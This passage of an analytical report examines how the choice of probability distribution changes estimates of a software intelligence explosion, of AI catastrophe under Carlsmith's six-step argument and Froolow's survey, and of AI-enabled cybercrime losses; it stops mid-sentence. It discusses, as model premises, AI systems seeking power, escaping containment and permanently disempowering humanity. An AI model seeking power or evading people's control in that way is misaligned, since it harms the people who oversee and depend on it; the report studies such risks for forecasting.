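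The interval is statistical, so the overconfidence of human experts isn't directly a problem. But it covers only the uncertainty included in the model. For each field, Ho and Whitfill had a single average rate of software progress instead of a year-by-year series. They chose fairly uninformative priors that make exponential growth, the borderline case, the typical outcome. With so little data, those priors probably still influence the result somewhat.

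A Bayesian analysis also produces a whole distribution for $r$, not just two percentiles. Ho and Whitfill published their code, so an analyst could find the share of that distribution above 1 without fitting any family. The choice of family arises only because later work used just the two ends of the interval.

### Three fits to the same interval

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, fitted a lognormal to the computer vision interval and found a 74.3% chance that $r$ exceeds 1. They then calculated how long an explosion would take. Solving the growth equation gives a waiting time, counted from full automation, of

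$$T=\frac{1}{\varepsilon g}=\frac{1}{\beta(r-1)g},$$

where $g$ is the initial growth rate, which they set to $\ln 2/4.5$, or 0.154 per month. $T$ is the time until the model reaches infinity. The pace of progress after time $t$ is $1/(1-t/T)$ times the initial pace, so it is ten times as fast after $0.9T$.

The table compares Li and colleagues' lognormal with uniform and normal fits to the same interval. They published the lognormal figures in the first, fourth and fifth rows, and all the other figures were calculated here with their values for $\beta$ and $g$.

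| | Lognormal | Uniform | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that $r$ exceeds 1 | 74% | 77% | 84% |
| Chance of tenfold faster progress within one year | 28% | 45% | 43% |
| Chance of tenfold faster progress within five years | 64% | 71% | 78% |
| Median wait, if $r$ exceeds 1 (months) | 17.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Chance of a wait over ten years, if $r$ exceeds 1 | 7.4% | 4.6% | 4.0% |

The lognormal gives the lowest chance of an explosion, and the slowest explosion if one happens, because its median for $r$ is 1.23, compared with 1.41 for the other two families. The gap is widest for a tenfold acceleration within a year of full automation, the outcome that would leave governments least time to react. Its chance is 28% under the lognormal and well over 40% under the others. Reporting only the chance that $r$ exceeds 1 would miss most of that disagreement.

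Li and colleagues describe their figures as illustrations, not forecasts of AI development, and note that the calculation doesn't validate the interval or the lognormal they fitted to it. Their calibration also combines an interval for computer vision with a $\beta$ averaged over all three fields. Centring the lognormal on the average $r$ of 1.39, with the same spread, would raise the chance that $r$ exceeds 1 by about ten percentage points (calculated here), as much as replacing the lognormal with a normal does.

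### Why the average wait is infinite

Suppose $r$ is certain to be above 1, so that an explosion always happens eventually in the model. Li and colleagues proved that the expected waiting time is still infinite if the distribution of $r$ has a continuous, positive density at 1. This is because the formula for the waiting time divides by $r-1$. With their calibration, the wait is about 5 years if $r$ is 1.1, 54 years if it is 1.01, and 540 years if it is 1.001 (calculated here).

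Values of $r$ that close to 1 are unlikely, but their probability doesn't shrink fast enough to offset the longer wait. Moving ten times closer to 1 makes the wait ten times as long and the probability about ten times as small, so each step adds the same amount to the average. Under the lognormal, values of $r$ between 1.001 and 1.01 have about a 1.2% probability and add 20 months to the average wait. Values between 1.0001 and 1.001 add another 20 months, and so on without end (calculated here).

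The same argument gives the chance of a very long wait. If $f(1)$ is the density of $r$ at the threshold, then for large $t$

$$P(T>t\mid r>1)\approx\frac{f(1)}{\beta g\,P(r>1)}\cdot\frac{1}{t}.$$

Li and colleagues give the constant in front of $1/t$ as 8.67 months for the lognormal. It is 5.5 months for the uniform and 4.5 months for the normal (calculated here).

All three families therefore have an infinite mean and a tail that shrinks as $1/t$, but they give different probabilities for any particular wait. The difference stays modest however long the wait. The chance of waiting more than a century is 0.72% under the lognormal and 0.38% under the normal (calculated here), a ratio of about 1.9, which barely changes at a thousand years. The ratio was about 47,000 for the 2-to-50-year interval, because the long waits came from the far tail of the fitted curve. Here they come from values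 of $r$ just above 1, well inside the interval for $r$, where ordinary families have fairly similar densities.

For the same reason, choosing a thinner-tailed family does not remove the infinite average wait, although it did remove the infinite expected loss in Weitzman's climate argument. Even a uniform distribution gives an infinite average wait if its range includes 1 and extends above it.

I don't think the infinite mean should worry anyone planning for AI, though, because the average wait is infinite only for some milestones. When $r$ is barely above 1, growth is almost exactly exponential, with software quality doubling every 4.5 months. Quality then improves a millionfold in about 7.5 years (calculated here), even though the model takes centuries to reach infinity. The average wait for any fixed improvement is therefore finite, given that $r$ is above 1. The average wait for progress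 to become ten times as fast is still infinite, because the pace hardly changes when $r$ is close to 1.

Software quality can become infinite at a finite date only under idealised assumptions. Li and colleagues show that this never happens if each improvement takes a fixed time, however short, to reach the automated researchers. Growth can still be extremely fast, since with a three-month delay and $r$ at 1.39, the logarithm of software quality doubles about every 6.4 months.

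Letting improvements arrive at random leaves the threshold at 1 but widens the range of possible dates. With $r$ known to be 1.39, the 90% range is 15.5 to 17.9 months if each improvement raises quality by 1%, and 9.7 to 31.9 months if each one doubles it. This randomness alone produces a thin, exponential tail. The date also depends on how a 4.5-month doubling time is interpreted. Without randomness, the explosion comes at 16.7 months if the doubling time sets the initial growth rate, and at 19.0 months if the first doubling must take exactly 4.5 months. This difference is smaller than the gap between the lognormal and uniform medians, but readers are even less likely to notice it.

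### Sensitivity near a threshold

The threshold of 1 lies inside the computer vision interval, so the interval alone only limits the chance of an explosion to between 5% and 95%. A smooth curve narrows this range mainly by fixing the median.

The three intervals in Ho and Whitfill's work show how much the threshold's position matters. Each probability in the table is the chance that $r$ exceeds 1. All but the first lognormal figure were calculated for this report.

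| Field | 90% interval for $r$ | Lognormal | Uniform | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.727–2.094 | 74% | 77% | 84% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.380–2.708 | 51% | 71% | 78% |
| Language models | 1.069–3.212 | 97% | 98% | 96% |

For reinforcement learning, switching from a lognormal to a normal adds 27 percentage points to the estimated chance of a software intelligence explosion. For language models, the switch makes almost no difference because the threshold lies just below the interval, and every fitted distribution must have at least 95% of its probability above 1.069. Under the lognormal, the estimate ranges from 51% to 97% depending on the field. Language models are arguably the most relevant field, yet Li and colleagues illustrated their result with the computer vision interval.

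The published central estimates help to choose between the families. According to Chan and colleagues, they range from 1.2 to 1.9 across the three fields. The normal fits have medians of 1.41, 1.54 and 2.14, so both ends of their range are too high. The lognormal medians are 1.23, 1.01 and 1.85 (all calculated here), and only the second, for reinforcement learning, falls outside the published range. The lognormal is the better default here, although its 51% chance for reinforcement learning is probably too low.

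### Computing power and the threshold

Ho and Whitfill doubt that $r$ should be compared with 1 at all. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and in a software explosion the number of automated researchers grows while the hardware doesn't. Suppose a 1% increase in computing power alone raises research output by $\epsilon_K$%, and that labour can partly make up for a shortage of it. An explosion then requires

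$$(1-\epsilon_K)\,r>1.$$

Ho and Whitfill put $\epsilon_K$ at about two-thirds, based on the share of OpenAI's research spending that went on computing. An explosion then requires $r>3$, and all their central estimates of $r$ are lower. For language models, the chance of an explosion drops from 97% to 7% with a lognormal, from 96% to 9% with a normal, and from 98% to 14% with a uniform (calculated here). If research strictly requires more computing power as well as more labour, no value of $r$ is high enough for an explosion.

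Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this bottleneck mixed, since better extrapolation from small experiments might get around it. They list other possible errors in $r$, in both directions. Computing power grew rapidly while the data accumulated, so some gains credited to better software may have come from larger computers, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. These problems have little to do with the family. An analyst who can't decide between 7% and 97% because of computing power would gain little from a better choice of family, which would change either figure by only a few points.

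### Two other simulations

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) replaces the single threshold with two, one for capability and one for efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. An explosion requires the returns on both to exceed 1, because efficiency gains alone eventually stall on the tasks that only humans can do, and capability gains alone spread a fixed stock of computers over more tasks. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the paper's simulations.

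Capability returns have a central estimate of 3.45 and a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency returns have a central estimate of 1.07, very close to the threshold of 1, and an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. If a reader had only that interval, the chance that efficiency returns exceed 1 would be 56% with a lognormal, 72% with a uniform and 82% with a normal (calculated here). But the central estimate rules out the uniform and the normal, whose medians would be about 1.5, while the lognormal's is 1.06. If 1.07 is the median, any smooth distribution of roughly this width must put only a little more than half of its probability above 1. Publishing a median alongside an interval takes almost no extra work and would remove most of the dispute over families in cases like this one.

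Tadepalli also found that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would resolve 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of about ten, so analysts should choose a source for it before choosing a distribution family.

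In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated the size and speed of an explosion, which also depend on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. That input is much closer to an elicited interval than $r$ is. One author interviewed people about possible efficiency gains beyond the level of the human brain, asked them to guess how large the gains would be, and had others review the results. In reply to a reader's comment, that author agreed that the uncertainty was far greater than the range in the simulation. A wider range would give more weight to the most dramatic explosions.

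The ceiling's effect on timing depends on $r$. With Li and colleagues' calibration and $r$ at 1.39, software improves a thousandfold in 15.5 months and a millionfold in 16.6, so raising the ceiling from a thousandfold to a millionfold makes the explosion only about a month longer. With $r$ at 1.1, the same change adds 16 months (calculated here).

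## Does the family decide the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe?

Some estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe split the path to disaster into steps, give each step a probability, and multiply the probabilities. If experts give wide intervals for the steps, changing the distribution family can change the result by a factor of 30. The best-known estimates avoid this by using single numbers or raw survey answers. They depend much more on how the modeller averages opinions and which paths the model includes than on the distribution family.

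### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the argument that most later models copy. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, and that make plans and understand what power would do for them. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true.

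| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
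| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. The first probability now looks far too low, since the AI Futures Model forecasts such systems within years. Setting it to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives 7.9% (calculated here).

Carlsmith also tried low and high values for the premises, which gave products from about 1% to 40%. A rough Guesstimate model that drew the probabilities at random from ranges gave a somewhat narrower range, because independent draws are rarely all low or all high. Carlsmith warned that this sampling misses some correlations. The footnotes describing the model don't name a distribution family, but the 5% estimate doesn't depend on one because it is the product of six single numbers.

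### Six intervals of 1% to 50%

Suppose an expert instead gives a 90% interval for each of the six steps, and every interval runs from 1% to 50%. An interval around a probability needs interpreting, since a one-off event either happens or doesn't. It could mean that the expert might settle on any figure in that range after months of further study.

If the uncertainties about the steps are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means, so the family affects the mean overall probability only through the mean it gives each step. The third column of the table assumes independence. The last column assumes complete dependence, so that if one step's probability is at its 90th percentile, the other five are too (all calculated here).

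| Family | Mean for each step | Overall, independent | Overall, fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25.5% | 0.03% | 0.30% |
| Normal | 25.5% | 0.03% | 0.33% |
| Beta | 18.4% | 0.004% | 0.37% |
| Logit-normal | 15.0% | 0.0011% | 0.53% |
| Lognormal | 14.3% | 0.0009% | Impossible |

With six independent steps, the uniform distribution gives an overall probability about 30 times the lognormal's, because each step contributes a factor of 1.8 and these factors multiply.

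The lognormal also puts 1.3% of its probability above 100%, and those draws account for 15% of its mean. Discarding them lowers the overall probability from 0.0009% to 0.0004%. With fully dependent steps, the lognormal gives an impossible average probability of about 14,000, because a few enormous draws are multiplied by themselves. The normal puts 4.3% of its draws below zero, so about 23% of simulation runs would contain at least one negative probability (all figures calculated here).

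Beta and logit-normal fits can't produce such values, but their overall probabilities still differ by a factor of more than three when the steps are independent. The logit-normal has a lower mean than the beta but a longer upper tail. When the steps' probabilities rise and fall together, their high values coincide, and the logit-normal gives the higher overall probability.

Dependence between the steps matters more than the choice between these two families. Treating the steps as fully dependent instead of independent multiplies the beta's estimate by about 95 and brings the estimates from the four usable families within a factor of two of one another. Real uncertainty about the steps probably lies between these two extremes. Someone who learns that AI systems are harder to control than expected should raise several probabilities at once.

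The factor of 30 also requires very wide intervals. With every interval at 20% to 60%, the uniform gives 0.41% and the lognormal 0.24% (calculated here). If the expert gives a mean for each step, as Carlsmith in effect did, and the steps are independent, every family with those means gives the same product.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist who writes as Froolow, is the fullest published attempt to put distributions on Carlsmith's steps. It was entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the risk at 15% if advanced AI is built and said that an estimate below 3% would be a major change. The essay's headline estimate is 1.6%, and it argues that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

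Froolow surveyed 42 readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and two related websites, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's structure but assumed that advanced AI would be invented and separated AI that escapes control from AI that people misuse. Averaging the answers to each question and multiplying the averages gave an 18.7% probability of catastrophe. The respondents' direct estimates of the overall probability averaged 23.2%.

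The simulation uses a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no alien civilisations. It picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six questions and multiplies the six answers. In the 5,000 repetitions reported in the essay, slightly over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

The essay does not fit the steps to a distribution family. Froolow tried beta curves, matching the mean and variance of the answers, but found the curves implausible. The closest the essay comes to choosing a tail is changing answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%. It does this because it summarises the results with the geometric mean of odds, which would be zero if any single result were zero.

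Froolow attributes the low result to the way probabilities multiply. After four draws of 60% and one of 10%, the product is about 1%, and even a draw of 100% on the last step can't raise it. This correctly explains why most products are small, but it doesn't show that people who multiply averages overestimate the risk, because a minority of very large products balances the small ones in the average.

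### What produced the 1.6%

The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% combines several effects. In reply to readers, Froolow calculated further averages that allow them to be separated.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The choice of average affects the estimate most. Replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean of odds divides the estimate by 6 in the first row and by 7.5 in the second. As with survey forecasts, the geometric mean gives extreme values more influence, so the many tiny products lower it.

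Mixing different respondents' answers amounts to assuming that the steps are independent, and it lowers the arithmetic mean from 17.3% to 9.65%. This comparison is approximate because some respondents skipped questions. Some respondents were generally pessimistic and others generally optimistic, but the simulation doesn't keep each person's answers together. One reader imagined two forecasters, one who answers 10% at every step and one who answers 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation mixes their answers at random, the average falls to 2.6% (calculated here). Froolow accepted that correlated answers were the method's main weakness and might be lowering the result by about half.

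When the steps are independent, the spread of the answers has no effect on the arithmetic mean. Multiplying the arithmetic mean of the answers to each question gives 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation's average. But spread lowers the geometric mean. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, at a reader's suggestion, the headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%, so a few respondents with very low answers accounted for much of the result.

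Taking the geometric mean of odds for each of the six questions and multiplying the results gives 18.7%, while multiplying the arithmetic means gives 9.74%. The geometric mean of odds gives extra weight to answers close to 100%, and most answers were high, so it raised the figures for the steps. Multiplying each person's answers first and then pooling the products in the same way gives 2.3%, because many of the products were close to zero and lowered the average. A modeller who believes in pooling opinions this way could defend either 18.7% or 2.3%, though the first is about eight times the second.

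The claim that the risk is probably below 3% does not use the geometric mean, so some of these objections do not apply to it. But it does depend on the sample, because only 35% to 40% of the products were below 3% among the self-described experts alone.

### Which average should a bettor use?

Several readers objected that if the simulated products are taken as the risks in possible worlds, the overall probability has to be their arithmetic mean. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be biased 98% towards heads or 98% towards tails, and someone wins a bet if both this coin and a fair coin land heads. The chance of winning is either 49% or 1%, which averages to 25%, so a bet that pays \$80 for a win and costs \$20 for a loss is worth taking. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%, which makes the same bet look bad (calculated here).

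The essay's own results lead to the same conclusion. If there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, that chance alone contributes at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, so the overall probability cannot be 1.6%.

Froolow replied that the geometric mean of odds is a sensible default for combining forecasts from different people. Its supporters cite two large comparisons in which it beat the mean of probabilities. This is a reasonable argument for using it to pool the considered views of 42 people, but a much weaker one for using it to average 5,000 random combinations of their answers, most of which match no respondent's view. Froolow conceded that there might be no principled reason to prefer either average here, and said that the distribution mattered more than any single summary of it.

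The defence of distributions used the example of a house that may have been wired by a bad electrician. An owner who sees a 10% yearly risk of fire might buy expensive insurance, but one who learns that the risk is either 1% or 50%, depending on who did the wiring, should first find out who did it. On this view, funders should try to learn whether AI risk is high or low before they choose a strategy. The most informative question in the essay was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over.

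That is good advice if the distribution describes something that research could discover. The survey can't show that it does, because each respondent gave only one number per step, and the spread in the simulation comes from differences between respondents. Someone who answers 50% might believe that success depends on an unpredictable future event, or might think that the problem is either easy or nearly hopeless and not know which. These beliefs call for very different amounts of research.

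### When the steps leave out other routes

A model that requires every step to go wrong may also underestimate the risk. Carlsmith gives three reasons. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give later ones too low a probability. They may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the product. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith checked the second concern by rewriting the argument with three premises, which again gave about 5%. He acknowledged that this check was not very independent, because he was used to the original numbers.

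*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that asking how humanity could avoid a catastrophe, rather than how it could reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely, may bias people towards low estimates. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, similarly argued that it is survival that requires many things to go right, and put the risk above 77%. A group of superforecasters who considered Carlsmith's premises put it at 1%, and this disagreement did not involve a choice of distribution family.

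With the six intervals of 1% to 50%, the overall probability depends more on whether a catastrophe requires all six failures or just one than on the choice of family. If all six are needed, the probability is 0.03% with uniform fits and 0.0009% with lognormals. If any one is enough, and they are independent, it is 83% with uniforms and 60% with lognormals (calculated here). Nobody proposes exactly these two extremes for AI, but modellers should probably spend more time on how the failures combine than on choosing between a beta and a logit-normal.

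Froolow answered that critics who favoured other structures should publish their own models. The essay's literature search found only one model with explicit steps and probabilities, Carlsmith's, apart from reviews that put new numbers into it. Froolow also doubted that a different structure would necessarily raise the estimate for out-of-control AI, since it might raise the estimate for deliberate misuse instead. That is possible, but it doesn't justify treating one structure as certainly correct.

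In a later essay, Froolow addressed the problem by changing the model's structure while holding the probabilities of the steps at their means. Each run of the new model ends at the first of three events: an AI catastrophe, an unrelated catastrophe, or a solution to the problem of making AI safe. In the survey, the median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057 and the median date for a solution was 2060, so a model using only the medians would place the solution after the catastrophe. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first, so a model that samples the dates has the solution come first in some runs.

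This reduced the estimated risk from 9.8% to 6.7%. The starting figure is close to the arithmetic mean of the earlier simulations and far above their headline estimate of 1.6%. The timing results also depend on when advanced AI arrives. Moving its invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because researchers had longer to find a solution. Forecasters now expect much earlier dates, so the timing results are less reassuring than they were.

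### Models from 2025 and 2026

Most recent estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment don't use distributions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating this probability, often called p(doom), and that each figure reflects one person's judgement about timelines, technical difficulty and governance.

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity survives if any one of four safeguards works. The safeguards are that AI progress stalls for technical reasons, that humanity bans further development, that powerful AI has harmless goals, and that people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones failed, the chance of catastrophe is $0.5^4$, or 6.25%.

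Grossi notes that the last safeguard partly relies on the others, since people may need safe AI to supervise dangerous AI. Allowing for this raises the result from 6.25% to between 9% and 10%. Adding a fifth safeguard, also at 50%, for survival routes that nobody has thought of would halve the original 6.25%. If there were four such routes, each at 50%, the result would drop to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there may be no sensible basis for even a range. This objection is more basic than any about the family, because intervals for the known safeguards would not specify how many unknown ones there are.

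Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also use single values for the components of the probability. Their main conclusion, which holds for a wide variety of parameter choices, is that society should be willing to pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction even if that risk is low. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, decline to give a probability. They argue that multiplying the same factors for every scenario hides important differences. For example, a person can misuse an AI system that has very little autonomy.

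Distributions are more common in models of narrower harms, especially cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues use beta distributions for probabilities and multiply the estimates for the steps along each attack path. Each run of their simulation draws every input from the same expert. This keeps one person's pessimistic answers together and avoids the mixing of experts' answers that lowered Froolow's average. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the same procedure and also fits betas to probabilities.

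By contrast, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends combining the experts' opinions about each uncertain quantity into one distribution before it enters the model. If a program then samples those distributions independently, it will mix optimists' estimates with pessimists', as Froolow's did. In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), the modeller instead chooses how the events in a scenario depend on each other before sampling from their distributions.

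Tests of how the distribution family affects the result are hard to find in AI risk modelling. Beta and logit-normal distributions are both sensible choices for a probability, but for six independent steps with wide intervals, their estimates of the overall probability differ by a factor of more than three. A modeller could rerun a finished simulation with the second family with little extra work. Extinction estimates usually can't be tested this way, because their inputs are single numbers.

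## Do bounded distributions leave out the largest losses?

The most detailed published models of AI-enabled cybercrime give every input a hard upper limit. These limits remove the most extreme losses from the results, but they can also raise the average loss. It probably matters more that the experts estimate average damage and the models never simulate the rare, enormous attacks that may account for much of it.

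### From nine experts to a yearly loss

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published nine models of cybercrime in December 2025, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The models apply the general method of Murray and colleagues. Each model covers one kind of attacker and victim, and calculates the expected yearly loss in dollars by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.

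SaferAI calculated this loss at three levels of AI capability. At the baseline level, AI gives attackers no real help. The "state of the art" level matches the best systems of October 2025, which completed 55% of the tasks on one hacking benchmark and 12.5% on another. At the "saturated" level, AI can do every task on both. AI has improved so much since October 2025 that the saturated level is probably more relevant now than the "state of the art" level.

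SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small firms. It needed 50 estimates from each expert (ten factors at five levels of capability). Each estimate followed the four-step format, with a stated confidence between 50% and 100%. Language models simulated the experts for the other eight risk models.

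A program then fits betas to the probabilities and PERTs to the counts and dollar amounts. It treats the best guess as the mode, the highest point of the curve, because studies suggest that experts tend to report the mode when asked for a central value. With limits $a$ and $b$ and mode $m$, the PERT density is

$$f(x)\propto(x-a)^{4(m-a)/(b-a)}\,(b-x)^{4(b-m)/(b-a)}.$$

The program keeps the fitted lower limit above zero. If an expert claims 100% confidence, the limits are the expert's lowest and highest values. The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats.

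Murray and colleagues favored the beta family because it excludes impossible values and can take many shapes, including strong skew in either direction. It is also the standard choice for an unknown success rate, because updating a beta with data on successes and failures gives another beta.

These reasons for using a beta distribution are strong for probabilities, which can't exceed 1, but weaker for damage. The beta's convenient updating rule doesn't apply to dollar amounts, and the upper limit on damage comes from the fitting procedure, not from any known fact about attacks.

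### A maximum that nobody named

Suppose an expert is 90% sure that an attack would cause between $1,000 and $100,000 in damage, with a best guess of $10,000. No PERT distribution with positive limits can match this interval exactly. Because the curve's two exponents always add up to 4, its 95th percentile can be at most about 44 times its 5th. For an 80% interval, the upper end can be at most about 18 times the lower (both ratios calculated here).

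The fit therefore cannot match both ends of the interval. The table compares a PERT that keeps the upper end at 100 and has a lower limit of practically zero with the lognormal fitted to the same interval. All values were calculated for this report.

| | PERT | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of less than 1 | 1% | 5% |
| Median | 33 | 10 |
| Mean | 40 | 27 |
| Chance of more than 100 | 5% | 5% |
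| Chance of more than 201 | 0 | 1.6% |
| Chance of more than 1,000 | 0 | 0.05% |

The PERT's maximum is about 201, and the lognormal puts 1.6% of its probability above that. But the PERT has the higher mean, because 10 is its mode and most of its probability is well above 10. In the lognormal, 10 is the median and the mode is only 1.4.

In the earlier example of three independent factors with this interval, PERT fits would limit the product to about 8.1 million, whereas with lognormal fits it occasionally exceeds ten million. But the expected product would be about 65,000 with PERT fits, more than three times the lognormal figure (calculated here). The limits therefore matter more to a reader who wants to know the chance of a very large loss than to one who only wants the average.

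### Average damage and bad years

The distributions in these models describe uncertainty about averages. Each run draws one possible value for every average and calculates the expected loss, with no further randomness. Suppose one attack succeeds every ten years on average and costs \$1 billion. The expected yearly loss is \$100 million. If the experts were certain of the frequency and the cost, the model's output would have no spread, even though most years would have no loss and some would have a loss of \$1 billion.

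Replacing the PERT with a lognormal wouldn't fix this, because it would only widen the uncertainty about the average. Murray and colleagues mention a two-level simulation as a possible extension. The outer loop would draw the uncertain averages, and the inner loop would simulate what happens in a particular year.

An estimate of average damage should include rare disasters, but experts may find it hard to allow for them. SaferAI's modellers think damage per attack probably has a fat tail, so rare catastrophes would account for a substantial share of the expected harm. If damage follows a power law with a tail index of 1.5, the costliest 1% of attacks cause 22% of all damage. With an index of 1.1, they cause 66% (calculated here). An expert who pictures ordinary attacks and estimates their average cost would leave out most of the damage from these rare attacks.

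Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates total risk when tails are fat, and recommend modelling the tails separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* adds that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, rather than an expected value.

### Human and simulated experts

Even with bounded inputs, the human experts' answers gave a distribution of total risk whose tail grew longer, relative to its spread, at each higher level of AI capability. The modellers measured this by subtracting the median from each distribution and dividing by the width of its middle half. The longer tails fit the reasons the experts gave, since at the saturated level they were judging systems that nobody had yet seen.

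"Heavier-tailed" is relative here, because a product of bounded factors is also bounded. Some of the tail may also come from disagreement between experts rather than any one expert's uncertainty. Each of the nine experts supplies one-ninth of the runs, so a single pessimist can determine everything above the 89th percentile. If eight experts put the loss at exactly \$1 million and the ninth at \$10 million, the mean is \$2 million, which is above the middle half of the distribution (calculated here). The mean also lay above the middle half in the human results.

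An expert whose best guess is far from the group average should arguably give a wide range, because so many peers disagree. For each expert, the modellers measured the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so at least some experts hardly widened their ranges when they were far from the others.

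The simulated experts were five personas played by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their distributions showed no steady growth in the tail, and their uncertainty was lowest at the state-of-the-art level. On the ransomware model, where a direct comparison is possible, their probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their counts and dollar amounts were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37 (calculated here). The human experts' estimate of how much AI increases total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

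In two of the nine models (espionage by the most capable state attackers and ransomware against large firms), the estimated risk fell when attackers gained access to state-of-the-art AI. The simulated experts intended part of this drop, arguing that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also often gave much narrower and more symmetric intervals than the skewed baseline intervals, which lowered the expected loss further.

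The PERT's mean, $(a+4m+b)/6$, shows how large this effect can be. With limits of 0 and 200 and a best guess of 10, the mean is 40. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess at 10 but gives a range that leads to limits of 5 and 15, the mean drops to 10. Modelled damage falls by three-quarters only because the interval's shape changed. If the same thing happens to two factors, their product falls to a sixteenth of its earlier value (calculated here). SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

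Expert review doesn't necessarily catch mistakes in the width of a range. Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model and sent it to a cybersecurity expert, with a warning that some values might be false. The expert objected to all three. In one case, the modellers had changed a best guess of 50%, with a range of 20% to 90%, to 85%, with a range of 60% to 95%. The expert suggested 60%, with a range of 40% to 80%. This moved the best guess most of the way back to the original, but the range was only 40 percentage points wide, compared with 70 in the original.

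### Adding a separate tail

Elija Perrier's *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* models the tail separately. An AI system behaves like some familiar, well-measured technology with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and fails in an extreme way with probability $\varepsilon$. The extreme losses follow a generalised Pareto distribution, the usual model for values beyond a high threshold $u$:

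$$P(Z>z)=\left(1+\frac{\xi(z-u)}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets the scale and $\xi$ sets how heavy the tail is. When $\xi$ is positive, the tail is a power law with index $1/\xi$.

Perrier leaves $\varepsilon$ and $\xi$ to expert judgement until data on AI failures accumulate, but $\xi$ is very hard to judge, and an expert's 90% interval does not determine it. Suppose 2% of failures are extreme and each costs at least \$100 million, with $\beta=\xi u$ so that the tail is a pure power law. These failures add \$4 million to the expected loss per failure if $\xi$ is 0.5, \$20 million if it is 0.9, and an infinite amount if it is 1 or more (calculated here).

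Perrier's demonstration uses invented parameters for a business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse, and delivers them. In one version, using AI at all three stages lowers the 95th percentile of the total from 43 to 31, but raises the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. A percentile alone can therefore be misleading. However, the heavier tail was an input to the simulation, so it isn't evidence about AI.

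One of the inputs also shows that a heavy-tailed family doesn't guarantee large values. Perrier draws the AI forecaster's occasional "extreme" errors from a lognormal with a mean of 3.7. The ordinary errors come from a normal with a standard deviation of 10 and have an average size of about 8 (calculated here), so the "extreme" errors are typically smaller than the ordinary ones.

### Losses that begin at a threshold

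A modeller could try to derive a heavy tail instead of assuming one. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, supposes that some property of an AI system, $c$, varies at random. Losses are zero while $c$ is below a critical value $c^*$, and the system jumps to a harmful state when $c$ exceeds $c^*$. The proof conflates two cases that have quite different tails.

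If the loss grows with the distance past the threshold, as $(c-c^*)^k$, then

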